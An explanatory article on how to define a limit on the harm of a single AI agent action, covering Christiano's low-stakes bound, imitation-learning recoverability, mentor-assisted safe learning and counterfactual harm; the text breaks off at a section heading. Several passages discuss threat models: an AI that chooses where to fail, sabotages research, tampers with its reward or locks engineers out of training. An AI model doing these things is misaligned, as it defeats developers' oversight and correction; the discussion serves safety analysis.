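# How to define a limit on the worst harm an AI agent can do in one action

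## Why anyone would limit the harm of a single action

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending emails, editing code, moving money or steering a car. It often takes thousands of actions in a row with nobody checking each one. Some arguments for the safety of these agents assume that no single action can do much damage. If that's true, people can watch the agent's work, notice its mistakes and train it to stop making them before the total damage becomes large. The assumption is probably fine for many present-day uses. But an argument can't rely on it until someone defines the damage of one action, and researchers have proposed several definitions that disagree even about simple cases.

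The vocabulary comes from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. For example, a program containing a language model might look after a company's customer database. The *agent* is whatever chooses what to do, in this case the program. An *action* is one thing it chooses to do, such as deleting a batch of old records. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation, such as "make a backup, then delete". *Utility* is a number for how good someone considers an outcome, so the company might score each lost record at minus £10. *Expected value* is the average of these numbers over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A 1% chance of losing £1,000 has an expected value of minus £10.

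*Action value* is the expected utility of taking an action now and following a stated policy from then on. Suppose the agent deletes the only backup of a database worth £1 million. If engineers make a new backup within the hour, the chance of losing the database in the meantime might be 0.01%, so the deletion costs £100 in expectation. If the agent carries on for a month with no backup, the chance might be 5%, and the expected cost is £50,000. The same deletion therefore has a different action value depending on the behaviour that follows it.

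### Low stakes and high stakes

Much of the interest in single actions goes back to the researcher Paul Christiano. In 2021 he proposed dividing the problem of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) according to how much one decision can matter. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it.

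Limiting the harm of each decision also limits the total harm an agent can do before its errors are corrected. Suppose a company buys a rival whose records use a different format, and its database agent starts making errors. Staff collect the errors and retrain the agent on them, and the errors fade. If the agent makes 1,000 decisions before the retraining takes effect, and none can cost more than £5, the errors cost at most £5,000. Christiano's formula for low stakes multiplies the same two quantities, the most harm one decision can do and the delay before retraining. The formula holds only if the retraining happens, so AI systems must not be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from the people running it. Even then, low stakes don't guarantee safety, because Christiano acknowledged that a world could still deteriorate in thousands of small steps that no human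 understood.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on the low-stakes assumption that no single action can do serious harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an agent that does AI research inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. Training is supposed to keep the share of bad actions below some small rate. Sabotaging the research would take at least a certain number of bad actions, and the argument succeeds if the agent can't take that many in one run. For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of one in 1,000 would take about ten bad ones, so the argument works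 if sabotage requires 200 bad actions but fails if it requires only one. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if it led to the worst available result. They also concede that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

The high-stakes part of the problem covers cases where one bad action can cause a catastrophe. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. Christiano evaluates a learning method by two separate numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the method collects if none occurs, so that a high reward can't make up for a catastrophe.

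Most of the theory of machine learning doesn't work like this. According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, nearly all of it assumes that an agent can recover from any error, which lets an algorithm try every possible behaviour and see what happens. A car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem strips the difficulty down to two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing tells the agent which is which. Learning by trial means gambling everything on the first try. (Their own remedy is to let the agent ask a mentor when it meets an unfamiliar situation.)

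Testing has the same problem. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI system to refuse catastrophic options when it really has them, but they can't test this by offering it those options without running the risk they want to rule out. Carlsmith doesn't regard this as hopeless in itself, since one can be confident that a close friend wouldn't commit murder given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. AI is harder because the system may be opaque and may be working against its testers.

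A good average offers little reassurance under these conditions. Navaie (2026) writes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI fields would count a 99.9% success rate as excellent, while a safety claim has to deal with the other 0.1%.

### Three meanings of "worst"

"The worst an agent can do in one action" can mean the worst action it might choose, the worst situation it might face, or the worst outcome that might follow by chance once it has acted. The harm can differ by factors of thousands between these three meanings.

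Suppose the database agent from the earlier example can either archive old records, which costs nothing, or delete them. When it chooses deletion, it deletes the wrong records 1% of the time. This mistake costs £1,000 in staff time if the backup works, but on one day in 1,000 the backup has silently failed and the mistake costs £1 million.

| What the figure assumes | Loss from the action |
|---|---|
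| The worst action (deletion), averaged over days and luck | about £20 |
| The worst action on the worst day, averaged over luck | £10,000 |
| The worst action on the worst day with the worst luck | £1,000,000 |

If a developer promises that no action costs more than £100, the promise holds on the first line, but the cost on the last line is 10,000 times that limit.

The limit applies to the worst action rather than the typical one because the agent's failures may not be accidental. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute observed in its 2025 research agenda that standard learning theory treats a small failure rate as if the failures were random, whereas the dangerous case is a capable system that chooses where to fail. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, 100 of them dangerous, and fails one time in 1,000. Random failures would hit a dangerous decision about once in ten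 such runs. A system that chooses where to fail could get all 100 dangerous decisions wrong within the same total of 1,000 failures.

A limit on the worst harm an action can do must specify which situations it covers. If it covers every conceivable situation, it will be enormous or meaningless, because one can always imagine a world in which sending an email starts a war. Carlsmith reasonably argues that an AI system needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* replaces the worst case with the probability that a model triggers a detector on a stated range of inputs. The paper assumes that the detector flags any action leading to large-scale harm.

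Situation and luck are also less separate than they look in the table. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, distinguishes uncertainty that comes from chance within a known environment from uncertainty about which environment one is in. The backup has already failed that day, but for an agent that hasn't checked, a failed backup is one more thing that might go wrong. So whether a disaster counts as a bad situation or as bad luck depends partly on what the agent, or the person doing the calculation, knows.

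A literal limit on the worst possible outcome would forbid nearly everything, since almost any action has some tiny chance of ending terribly. The usual response is to limit the expected loss instead, but this allows rare disasters. If the limit is £100 per action, it permits both a certain loss of £100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £100 million, because each has an expected loss of £100. An agent could take 100,000 actions of the second kind without breaking the rule, and it would have about a 9.5% chance of causing the disaster at least once.

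*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) includes a small driving problem in which a short route crosses three hazards and a longer one avoids them. Someone who judged the routes by expected outcome alone would always take the short one, even though the car crashes on about 27% of drives. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the standard criterion risk-neutral because it considers only the expected value, and notes that in some hazardous domains a good policy must never enter certain states. Safety researchers often measure harm separately and limit its expected value, but *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) warns that the tail of the distribution can still include unacceptably large harms.

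A defender of expected value can reply that if a disaster is worse than its monetary cost suggests, we should assign it a lower utility, so that the average reflects how bad it is. This works in principle, but the limit then depends on multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss, and nobody has good estimates of either for the disasters that worry people most.

### What a definition has to settle

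Even if everyone agreed on which "worst" they meant, they would still need to define the harm of one action, which involves four choices.

Anyone measuring the harm of an action needs something to compare the result with. It could be the result of the best action available, of doing nothing, or of what a competent employee would have done, or it could be the world as it stood a minute earlier. With a poor choice of comparison, a disaster may not count as harm. For example, some results in learning theory compare an agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell, a state where every action is equally bad, passes this test perfectly, because nothing it does there is worse than the best action available.

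A limit on harm depends on whose values are used to score the harm. A company might score a lost record at £10, but a patient whose medical history was in that record would score it differently, so a limit that satisfies the company may not protect the patient.

Anyone setting such a limit also has to state what they assume happens after the action. In the backup example, the same deletion cost £100 if engineers stepped in and £50,000 if the agent carried on alone, so a limit of £1,000 per action would permit it under the first assumption and forbid it under the second. Neither assumption is obviously right. The first counts only the harm that good behaviour afterwards couldn't repair, while the second also counts harm from whatever the agent goes on to do.

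The last choice is what counts as one action, and it can undo the other three. If an agent writes a script that sends 10,000 emails, that might be one action or 10,000. A limit of £10 per action allows £10 of harm if the whole script is one action, but £100,000 if each email counts separately. A developer could therefore meet a limit without changing the agent, by dividing its behaviour into smaller actions. Buhl and colleagues list this among their open problems, because their argument depends on counting bad actions and they have no settled unit to count in.

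Alek Westover, who works on AI safety at the Alignment Research Center, made notes on Christiano's definition. Christiano limits the difference in utility between the outputs a system might produce, given an assumption about how the system behaves afterwards. Westover found this subtle and asked why the definition uses utility differences, when it seems natural to ask how much harm a particular action causes. Westover left the question unanswered in the notes, with a reminder to work out Christiano's reasons.

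There are at least four ways to measure the harm of a single action: the expected utility lost (Christiano's approach), the harm compared with a default, the change in what remains achievable, and the probability of a harmful event.

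## The limit as lost expected utility

Christiano measures an action by the expected utility it loses. In his definition, an AI system receives T inputs in sequence and produces one output for each. An output can be any action, such as sending a message, issuing a command or waiting. U[t](y) is the expected utility if someone makes the system output y at step t and the system then behaves in an aligned way at every later step. ρ (rho) is an upper limit on U[t](y) − U[t](y′) for any two outputs y and y′ at any step. If ρ is 5, no output can result in an expected utility more than 5 units lower than another output at the same step would, provided the system behaves in an aligned way afterwards.

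The expectation starts from the state of the world just before step t, so damage from earlier steps doesn't count against the current one. Christiano also assumes that the system sometimes picks outputs at random, because the expected utility "given that the system outputs y" is undefined if the system never outputs y.

Because ρ limits the difference between two outputs, a missed opportunity counts as much as a breakage. If one output would earn a company £1 million and another would earn nothing, ρ is at least £1 million even when the system can't damage anything. (Measures that count only harm and ignore benefits treat this case differently.)

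### Why the system is aligned afterwards

The assumption about later steps stops the same loss from counting twice. In the earlier backup example, the deletion cost £100 if the backup was replaced promptly and £50,000 if it was missing for a month. Under Christiano's definition, the deletion counts as a £100 loss, because an aligned system would make a new backup straight away. If the actual agent doesn't, the other £49,900 counts against its later decisions to carry on without a backup.

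Suppose we instead scored each decision by what the actual agent goes on to do. The deletion would then cost the full £50,000. Failing to make a backup the next day would cost nearly £50,000 again, since a backup then would have removed nearly all the remaining risk. If the agent makes one such decision a day and the risk is steady, the month's figures add up to more than £700,000, even though the expected loss is only £50,000.

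### Adding up the losses

If y[t] is the system's actual output at step t and y\*[t] is the output an aligned system would have produced there, the loss at step t is U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]). With the aligned continuation, these single-step losses add up to exactly the total shortfall.

After the actual output y[t], the expected utility is U[t](y[t]), on the assumption that everything from then on is aligned. At the start of the next step an aligned system would output y\*[t+1] and continue in an aligned way, which has an expected utility of U[t+1](y\*[t+1]). Both expressions describe the same future, so on average

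U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]).

Each step therefore begins where the last one left off. Suppose an aligned system could achieve 100 units of utility at the outset, and the actual system makes three decisions:

| Step | Achievable before the output | Achievable after the output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| 2 | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| 3 | 97 | 60 | 37 |

The losses sum to 40, which is the difference between the 100 units achievable at the start and the 60 left at the end. The 97s cancel, and the same cancellation happens however many steps there are:

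sum of all the losses = U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]).

The right-hand side is the utility of aligned decisions throughout, minus the utility the system actually obtained. Learning theorists call this shortfall *regret*. (Christiano subtracts the other way round, which makes a shortfall negative, but regret is usually a positive number.)

The equation between steps holds only on average, because chance also changes what is achievable. For example, a disk might fail between steps 1 and 2 and lower the achievable utility from 97 to 90, though no decision caused the drop. Good and bad luck cancel out over many runs, so the expected losses still sum to the expected shortfall.

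Westover asks why Christiano uses utility differences when harm seems the more natural quantity. The reason is probably that when utility differences are added up over successive steps, the intermediate values cancel and leave the owner's overall loss. If a measure counted setbacks but ignored gains, those values wouldn't cancel, and the total wouldn't equal what the owner ends up losing.

### The same sum with any reference policy

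The comparison system doesn't have to be aligned. The derivation works for any policy that stays the same throughout, such as a competent employee's. In reinforcement learning, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the general result, now called the performance difference lemma, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They define the *advantage* of an action as the value of taking it and then following the reference policy, minus the value of following the reference policy from the start. The lemma states that the difference in value between any two policies equals the average advantage of one policy's actions over the other, multiplied by the effective number of steps. They prove it by adding and subtracting the reference policy's value at every step and regrouping the terms, which produces the same cancellation as in the table. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and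 Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the lemma as a way of assigning credit, since it divides the difference in value between two policies among individual actions.

If the reference policy isn't the best one available, some losses can be negative. Suppose an employee could achieve an expected utility of 100 from the starting point. The agent's first action raises that to 104, and its second lowers it to 90. The losses are −4 and 14, which sum to the net shortfall of 10.

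The lemma also holds with the two policies swapped. Each action's value would then assume that the actual system takes over afterwards, and the sum would run over the situations an aligned system would have met. This version is much less useful for oversight, because developers can observe the situations their own system meets and collect training data there, but they have no record of the situations a hypothetical aligned system would have met.

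### The regret target

In a low-stakes setting, Christiano aims for the system's total utility to be within O(ρk√T) of an aligned system's. Here k is the latency, meaning that the developers can train the system on everything up to step t in time for its decision at step t + k. The O means "at most some constant times", where the constant doesn't depend on ρ, k or T.

Suppose ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 1,000,000. The square root of T is 1,000, so the target is a shortfall of about 10,000, or 0.01 per decision, up to the constant. If the system never learned from its mistakes, it could lose 1 unit on every decision, or 1,000,000 in all. The table shows how the target changes with the length of the deployment for the same ρ and k.

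| Decisions (T) | Target for the total shortfall | Per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The target in the first row adds no protection, because a system with ρ = 1 can't lose more than 100 units in 100 decisions anyway. The target only becomes useful once T is well above k². Even then, the total allowed shortfall keeps growing with T, and only the average per decision falls. If ρ were 1,000, the last row would allow a shortfall of 10 million units. This is why Christiano adds that the target is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

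The √T comes from *online learning*, the study of programs that must perform well while still learning. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, shifts a model slightly after each example. Small shifts make learning slow, but large ones let the noise in single examples change the model too much. With the best shift size, the accumulated loss grows in proportion to √T. It is also proportional to ρ, because the noise in the feedback depends on how much utility can differ between outputs.

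Christiano uses this argument to separate the problem of choosing a training objective from the problem of anticipating every dangerous situation. If ρk is small enough for retraining to catch errors before much expected utility is lost, developers don't have to solve the second problem. They mainly need an objective that rewards the right behaviour on the decisions that actually come up.

The argument makes some large assumptions. Christiano assumes that the developers can compute U[t](y) exactly. He works through only the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to be much the same. He also notes that the usual bound compares a system with one fixed target, whereas his aligned comparison can improve during training, but he thinks similar methods cover this.

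The most important assumption is convexity. A loss function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, so training can't get stuck in a worse one. The √T guarantee for gradient descent depends on convexity, but neural networks don't have convex loss functions.

For neural networks, Christiano offers two informal arguments. First, if gradient descent fails to find the best model, the failure should handicap aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best *learnable* aligned model. Second, anyone who proposes an alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is roughly what the regret bound needs. He was prepared to change his mind if experiments contradicted this, and in 2021 he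 knew of none that did. These arguments are reasonable grounds for optimism, but the O(ρk√T) bound has been proved for convex problems and is still a conjecture for the systems people deploy.

### Recoverability in imitation learning

Researchers who train programs to copy an expert had been using almost the same quantity as ρ for a decade. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, records an expert's decisions and trains a program to predict them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's errors can compound, because one mistake takes it into situations the expert never faced, where it has no examples to copy and makes further mistakes.

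Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how far such losses can grow. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the program disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations the expert meets, then over T steps the program's expected loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With 100 steps and one error per thousand decisions, that is 10, because about one run in ten contains a mistake and a single mistake can add loss on up to 100 steps.

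They then assume a limit u on the loss from one wrong action. If the program makes a mistake and the expert takes over immediately, the loss over the rest of the task is at most u more than if the expert had made that decision too. The total extra loss is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into. In the example, this bound is 0.2 instead of 10 when u = 2. It is 10 again when u = 100, where one mistake can ruin the whole run.

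The proof replaces the expert with the program one decision at a time. If the program makes the first 40 decisions in one run and the first 41 in another, and the expert makes the rest, the runs differ only in who makes decision 41. Their costs therefore differ by at most u, and only when the program gets that decision wrong. Adding up these differences for every decision gives the total difference between the program and the expert. This is Christiano's sum with the expert in place of the aligned system.

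Whether u is small depends on the task. Ross and colleagues point out that u stays constant as the task gets longer if the expert can recover within a few steps, as a driver can after drifting slightly out of lane. At worst, u grows with the length of the task.

They propose an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to achieve a low error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. As the program acts, the expert labels each of these situations with the correct action, and the program then trains on all the labels collected so far. Christiano's retraining on the decisions that arise in deployment has the same purpose.

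*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls this limit the recoverability parameter, μ. It is the most expected utility that an agent can lose by taking one action other than the expert's, with the expert in control afterwards. Unlike ρ, it ignores actions that improve on the expert's.

Their paper also shows that errors can grow slowly even when μ isn't small. In their notation, a task has H steps, and a whole run can earn at most R. The program learns from n runs and chooses from N candidate policies. The last column below uses H = R = 100, n = 1,000, μ = 2 and ln N = 10 (about 22,000 candidates), and ignores constants.

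| Method | Limit on the shortfall | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, standard analysis | R × H × ln N / n | 100 |
| DAgger | μ × H × ln N / n | 2 |
| Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss | R × ln N / n | 1 |

Logarithmic loss penalises the program more when it gave the expert's action less probability. With this change, plain copying does at least as well as DAgger unless μ is below 1. The result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that all the steps share a single policy, and that the candidate policies include the expert's. Foster and colleagues also trained programs on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that long and short tasks were comparable. They found that the shortfall didn't grow as the tasks got longer.

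This doesn't help much when the stakes are high, because the formula still contains R, the most that a whole run can lose. The method keeps the expected shortfall low by making deviations from the expert rare, but a deviation can still lose as much as before. Foster and colleagues also found that when the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length, although linear growth is possible again under a condition similar to recoverability.

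### Learning when some actions are irreversible

Without a limit such as ρ, the environment may contain traps, like Hell in the earlier two-action problem. The √T target is then little use, because a system can meet it while making 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and any of them could be fatal.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what an agent can still achieve if it has a mentor. At each step the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, and the product of these chances is the chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The goal is for total regret to approach zero as runs get longer, whereas ordinary online learning requires only that average regret does.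 The agent should also ask less and less often.

In general it can't do both. If the agent asks for help at a rate that falls to zero, there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof constructs such an environment from inputs that are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose we divide this range into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the rest. The risky action's chance of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section and falls to zero at the edges, averaging 1 in 40,000. An agent that faces a million inputs and asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the others, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe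 is about 1 in 77,000.

This environment is a problem for anyone who relies on ρ alone. If a catastrophe costs 1 unit of utility, no single action loses more than 0.00005 units and ρ√T is only 0.05, but the actual shortfall is nearly 1. The regret target depends on the system learning from feedback on its decisions. This agent gets feedback only when it asks, and the right answers follow no pattern it could learn from a few questions. The single-step loss therefore has to be small, and the problem also has to be one the system can learn.

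When the mentor's behaviour does follow a learnable pattern, a much better result can be proved. As the run gets longer, both the total regret and the rate of questions approach zero. The proof also assumes *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If a doctor explains how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same advice is probably fine for a 3.1 mm spot. The algorithm mostly follows a standard online learner, which limits the number of mistakes. Before acting, it checks how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor recommended the same action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks the mentor. Under local generalisation, the harm from an unassisted mistake is then at most a constant times the threshold. The algorithm therefore creates its own limit on single-step harm, by acting alone only where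 a mistake would do little harm.

An agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe, so a guarantee of safety alone isn't enough. In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues prove that the same approach earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in environments with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many possible situations. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of situations, so an agent could eventually ask the mentor about every one.

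The proof divides regret differently from Christiano's sum. One part measures how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's, and the other measures how much worse its actions are in the situations it reaches. An agent that falls into a trap early therefore keeps accumulating regret for the rest of the run, even if it does everything right afterward.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits on the average regret and on the share of decisions that need a question are both T to the power −1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. When T is a million decisions, the result is about 3% for n = 1 and about 53% for n = 10. A realistic description of an office computer or a busy street would need far more than ten dimensions. The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current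 method can do, and the mentor has to be safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the earlier paper that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

### Objections

Nobody has the true utility function or an aligned system to compare with, which is an obvious objection to Christiano's definition. Christiano accepts this. Which decision was best may depend on facts that emerge years later, so he would settle for an agent that does as well as the aligned system in subjective expectation, meaning by the best estimate available at the time. Also, ρ is only an upper limit, so it can sometimes be estimated without knowing the utility of every action. If an agent can do nothing of consequence except spend up to £500 from a prepaid account, its owner can roughly estimate the maximum loss. The maximum is much harder to estimate for an agent that sends emails or writes code, because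 the effects aren't limited by an account balance.

A human expert can sometimes stand in for the aligned system. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe AggreVaTe, an algorithm that measures nearly the same quantity as U[t](y). It interrupts the program at a random moment, tries an action, gives control to the expert and records how well the rest of the task goes. This works in a simulator or on a low-stakes task, but nobody would use it on a real system to measure the effect of deleting a hospital's records.

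The stand-in can also be too good. Ross and Bagnell imagine two roads to the same destination, a short one with cliffs on both sides and a longer safe one. The expert drives the cliff road without trouble, but no policy the program can learn would stay on it. If we score the choice of road by how well the expert would do afterwards, the cliff road looks better, so the program takes it and eventually falls off. The losses still sum to the right total, but nearly all of the loss appears at the final swerve, when it's too late to do anything, and none at the choice of road. Christiano's version partly avoids this by comparing the system with an aligned one of similar ability, but then ρ depends on how capable that aligned system would be, which is hard to know in advance.

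Christiano uses ρ to describe the environment, and developers have to keep it small by controlling what the agent can reach. Another objection, that the agent can't use ρ as a rule, is true but doesn't count against this use. To obey "never lose more than 5 units", the agent would have to compute U[t](y) for every option, and if it could do this accurately, it could simply pick the best one. One commenter on his proposal thought its main attraction was that it makes an assumption about the environment. Such an assumption is harder to abuse than the obvious alternative, which is to assume that the AI system is trying to pursue the true objective, because that takes for granted a property of the system the developers are building. Christiano mostly agreed, but admitted that some room for abuse remains, because U depends partly on the training procedure. Another commenter wondered whether assuming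 fixed low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in the real world.

In the same discussion, the commenter suggested that the low-stakes assumption mostly rules out reward tampering, where a system interferes with the signal that trains it, by definition. On this reading, a system could still gradually shift its designers' preferences during training, but it couldn't rewrite its reward or take over the training process. Christiano replied that he was making an empirical claim that the reward is protected in some real settings, not declaring tampering impossible, and that the assumption doesn't cover a training method that creates high stakes of its own.

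His reply convincingly defends the assumption, but a small ρ doesn't show that the reward is protected. Suppose an agent locks its engineers out of the training system. U[t](y) assumes aligned behaviour from the next step onwards, and an aligned agent would let the engineers straight back in, so the measured loss might be a few minutes of their time. But the real agent keeps them out, so retraining stops and k has no upper limit. Developers therefore have to show separately that Christiano's condition about the training process holds.

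## The limit as harm compared with a default

Christiano's ρ treats a missed gain like a loss, but ethics and law usually don't. For example, a stranger who declines to give you a kidney hasn't harmed you, even if you would have benefited from it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) points out that medical ethics puts a doctor's duty not to harm patients above the duty to benefit them, and that a negligence claim has to establish significant harm.

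Total utility also lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. Suppose a hospital's database agent sells 1,000 patients' medical histories to an insurer. If the hospital gains more than the patients lose, total utility rises even though the patients are worse off. Protecting them requires a measure that counts their losses separately.

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. "Counterfactual" means that the comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, not with how things were before. If a patient gets worse after taking a drug but would have got even worse without it, the drug didn't harm her under this definition.

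### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the idea with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, so an agent that considers only recovery rates has no reason to prefer either. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

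To calculate this difference, Richens and colleagues use a *structural causal model*. In such a model, an equation gives each variable's value from its direct causes and from random factors that the model doesn't explain. Here the random factors are three independent traits that doctors can't see. Half the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if she is robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 recovers if she isn't allergic. A patient's traits therefore determine what would happen to her under every treatment, including those she never receives.

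| Per 1,000 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 800 | 800 |
| Die | 200 | 200 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 100 |

Treatment 1 fails only in resistant patients who aren't robust, and they would also have died without treatment. Treatment 2 kills 200 allergic patients, 100 of whom were robust and would have recovered without treatment.

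### The formula for counterfactual harm

The general formula compares the action with a *default action*, which in this example is giving no treatment. If the agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, y) = sum over y\* of P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(default, y\*) − U(a, y)).

Here y\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U is the utility of the person affected. The full formula also includes the situation in which the agent acts. The calculation first uses the actual outcome to update the probabilities of the hidden factors. It then replaces the action with the default in the model's equations and recomputes the outcome with the same hidden factors to find how much better off the person would have been.

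Suppose recovery is worth 1 and death 0. If a patient dies after treatment 2, we know she was allergic, but there's still a 50% chance that she was robust, so the harm is 0.5. If she recovers, the harm is 0. The "max" keeps the harm from going below zero, so curing one patient can't offset causing another's death.

The agent judges an action in advance by averaging its harm over the possible outcomes. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, with an average harm of 0.5 per death, so its expected harm is 0.1. A matching formula measures benefit, and Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Both are therefore 0.3 better than no treatment, so someone who looks only at expected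 utility can't tell them apart.

The proposed remedy is to maximise U − λh, where λ (lambda) is the agent's aversion to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. In general, the agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only in exchange for at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit.

Penalising harm differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. The trade can't leave her worse off, but an assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never chooses it, whatever the size of the penalty. With a small penalty it multiplies the investment, and with a larger one it cancels, because it treats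 the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade once λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20.

### Why outcome data aren't enough

Richens and colleagues prove that no change to the score, such as having doctors give a lower rating to deaths after treatment 2, avoids these problems in every environment.

An objective is *factual* if it depends only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome. Expected utility, ordinary reward functions and ratings from human reviewers are all factual. An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An agent that maximises the expected value of U − λh, where U is utility and h is harm, never chooses a strictly harmful action, for any λ above zero. But for every factual objective, some change in how actions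 lead to outcomes can make an agent that maximises it choose strictly harmful actions, even if developers retrain the agent in the new environment. This result assumes that the default action and at least two others have overlapping ranges of utility, so that none of them is better than another whatever happens.

The proof uses environments that have the same outcome data but differ in harm. Suppose a hospital must choose between treatment 2 and a treatment 3, which also has an 80% recovery rate and always has an expected harm of 0.1. In one environment, only robust patients have the allergy, so everyone treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, and its expected harm is 0.2. In another, only patients who would have died untreated have the allergy, and its expected harm is 0. The recovery rates are the same in both environments, so a factual objective ranks the treatments the same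 way in both. Whichever treatment it ranks higher is the more harmful one in one of the environments.

This is a strong result about what a score can express, but it doesn't show that such shifts are common. If two environments produce identical outcome data, the harm-averse agent also can't tell from the data which one it is in, so it avoids the mistake only if it gets the correct causal model from somewhere else.

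### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and related disorders. They used a published statistical model that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. Other researchers had fitted the model to randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero, so harm meant that a patient's symptoms ended up worse than they would have been without the drug.

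The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose 0.2% less effective than the 19.3 mg dose halved the expected harm, and one 2% less effective cut it by 90%.

With the published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. The 90% reduction is therefore small in absolute terms, and λ has to be very large to make a difference. The calculation also leaves out side effects, because utility depends only on symptoms. I would treat the experiment as showing that the formula can be computed for a realistic model, rather than as advice about doses.

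Richens and colleagues then tested risk aversion in the same setting. In the original model, penalising variance also led to lower and less harmful doses. But when they changed the model so that outcomes varied a lot among untreated patients and higher doses reduced the variation, the same penalty led to doses that were less effective and more harmful than the dose with the best average result.

### Causal harm and the default utility

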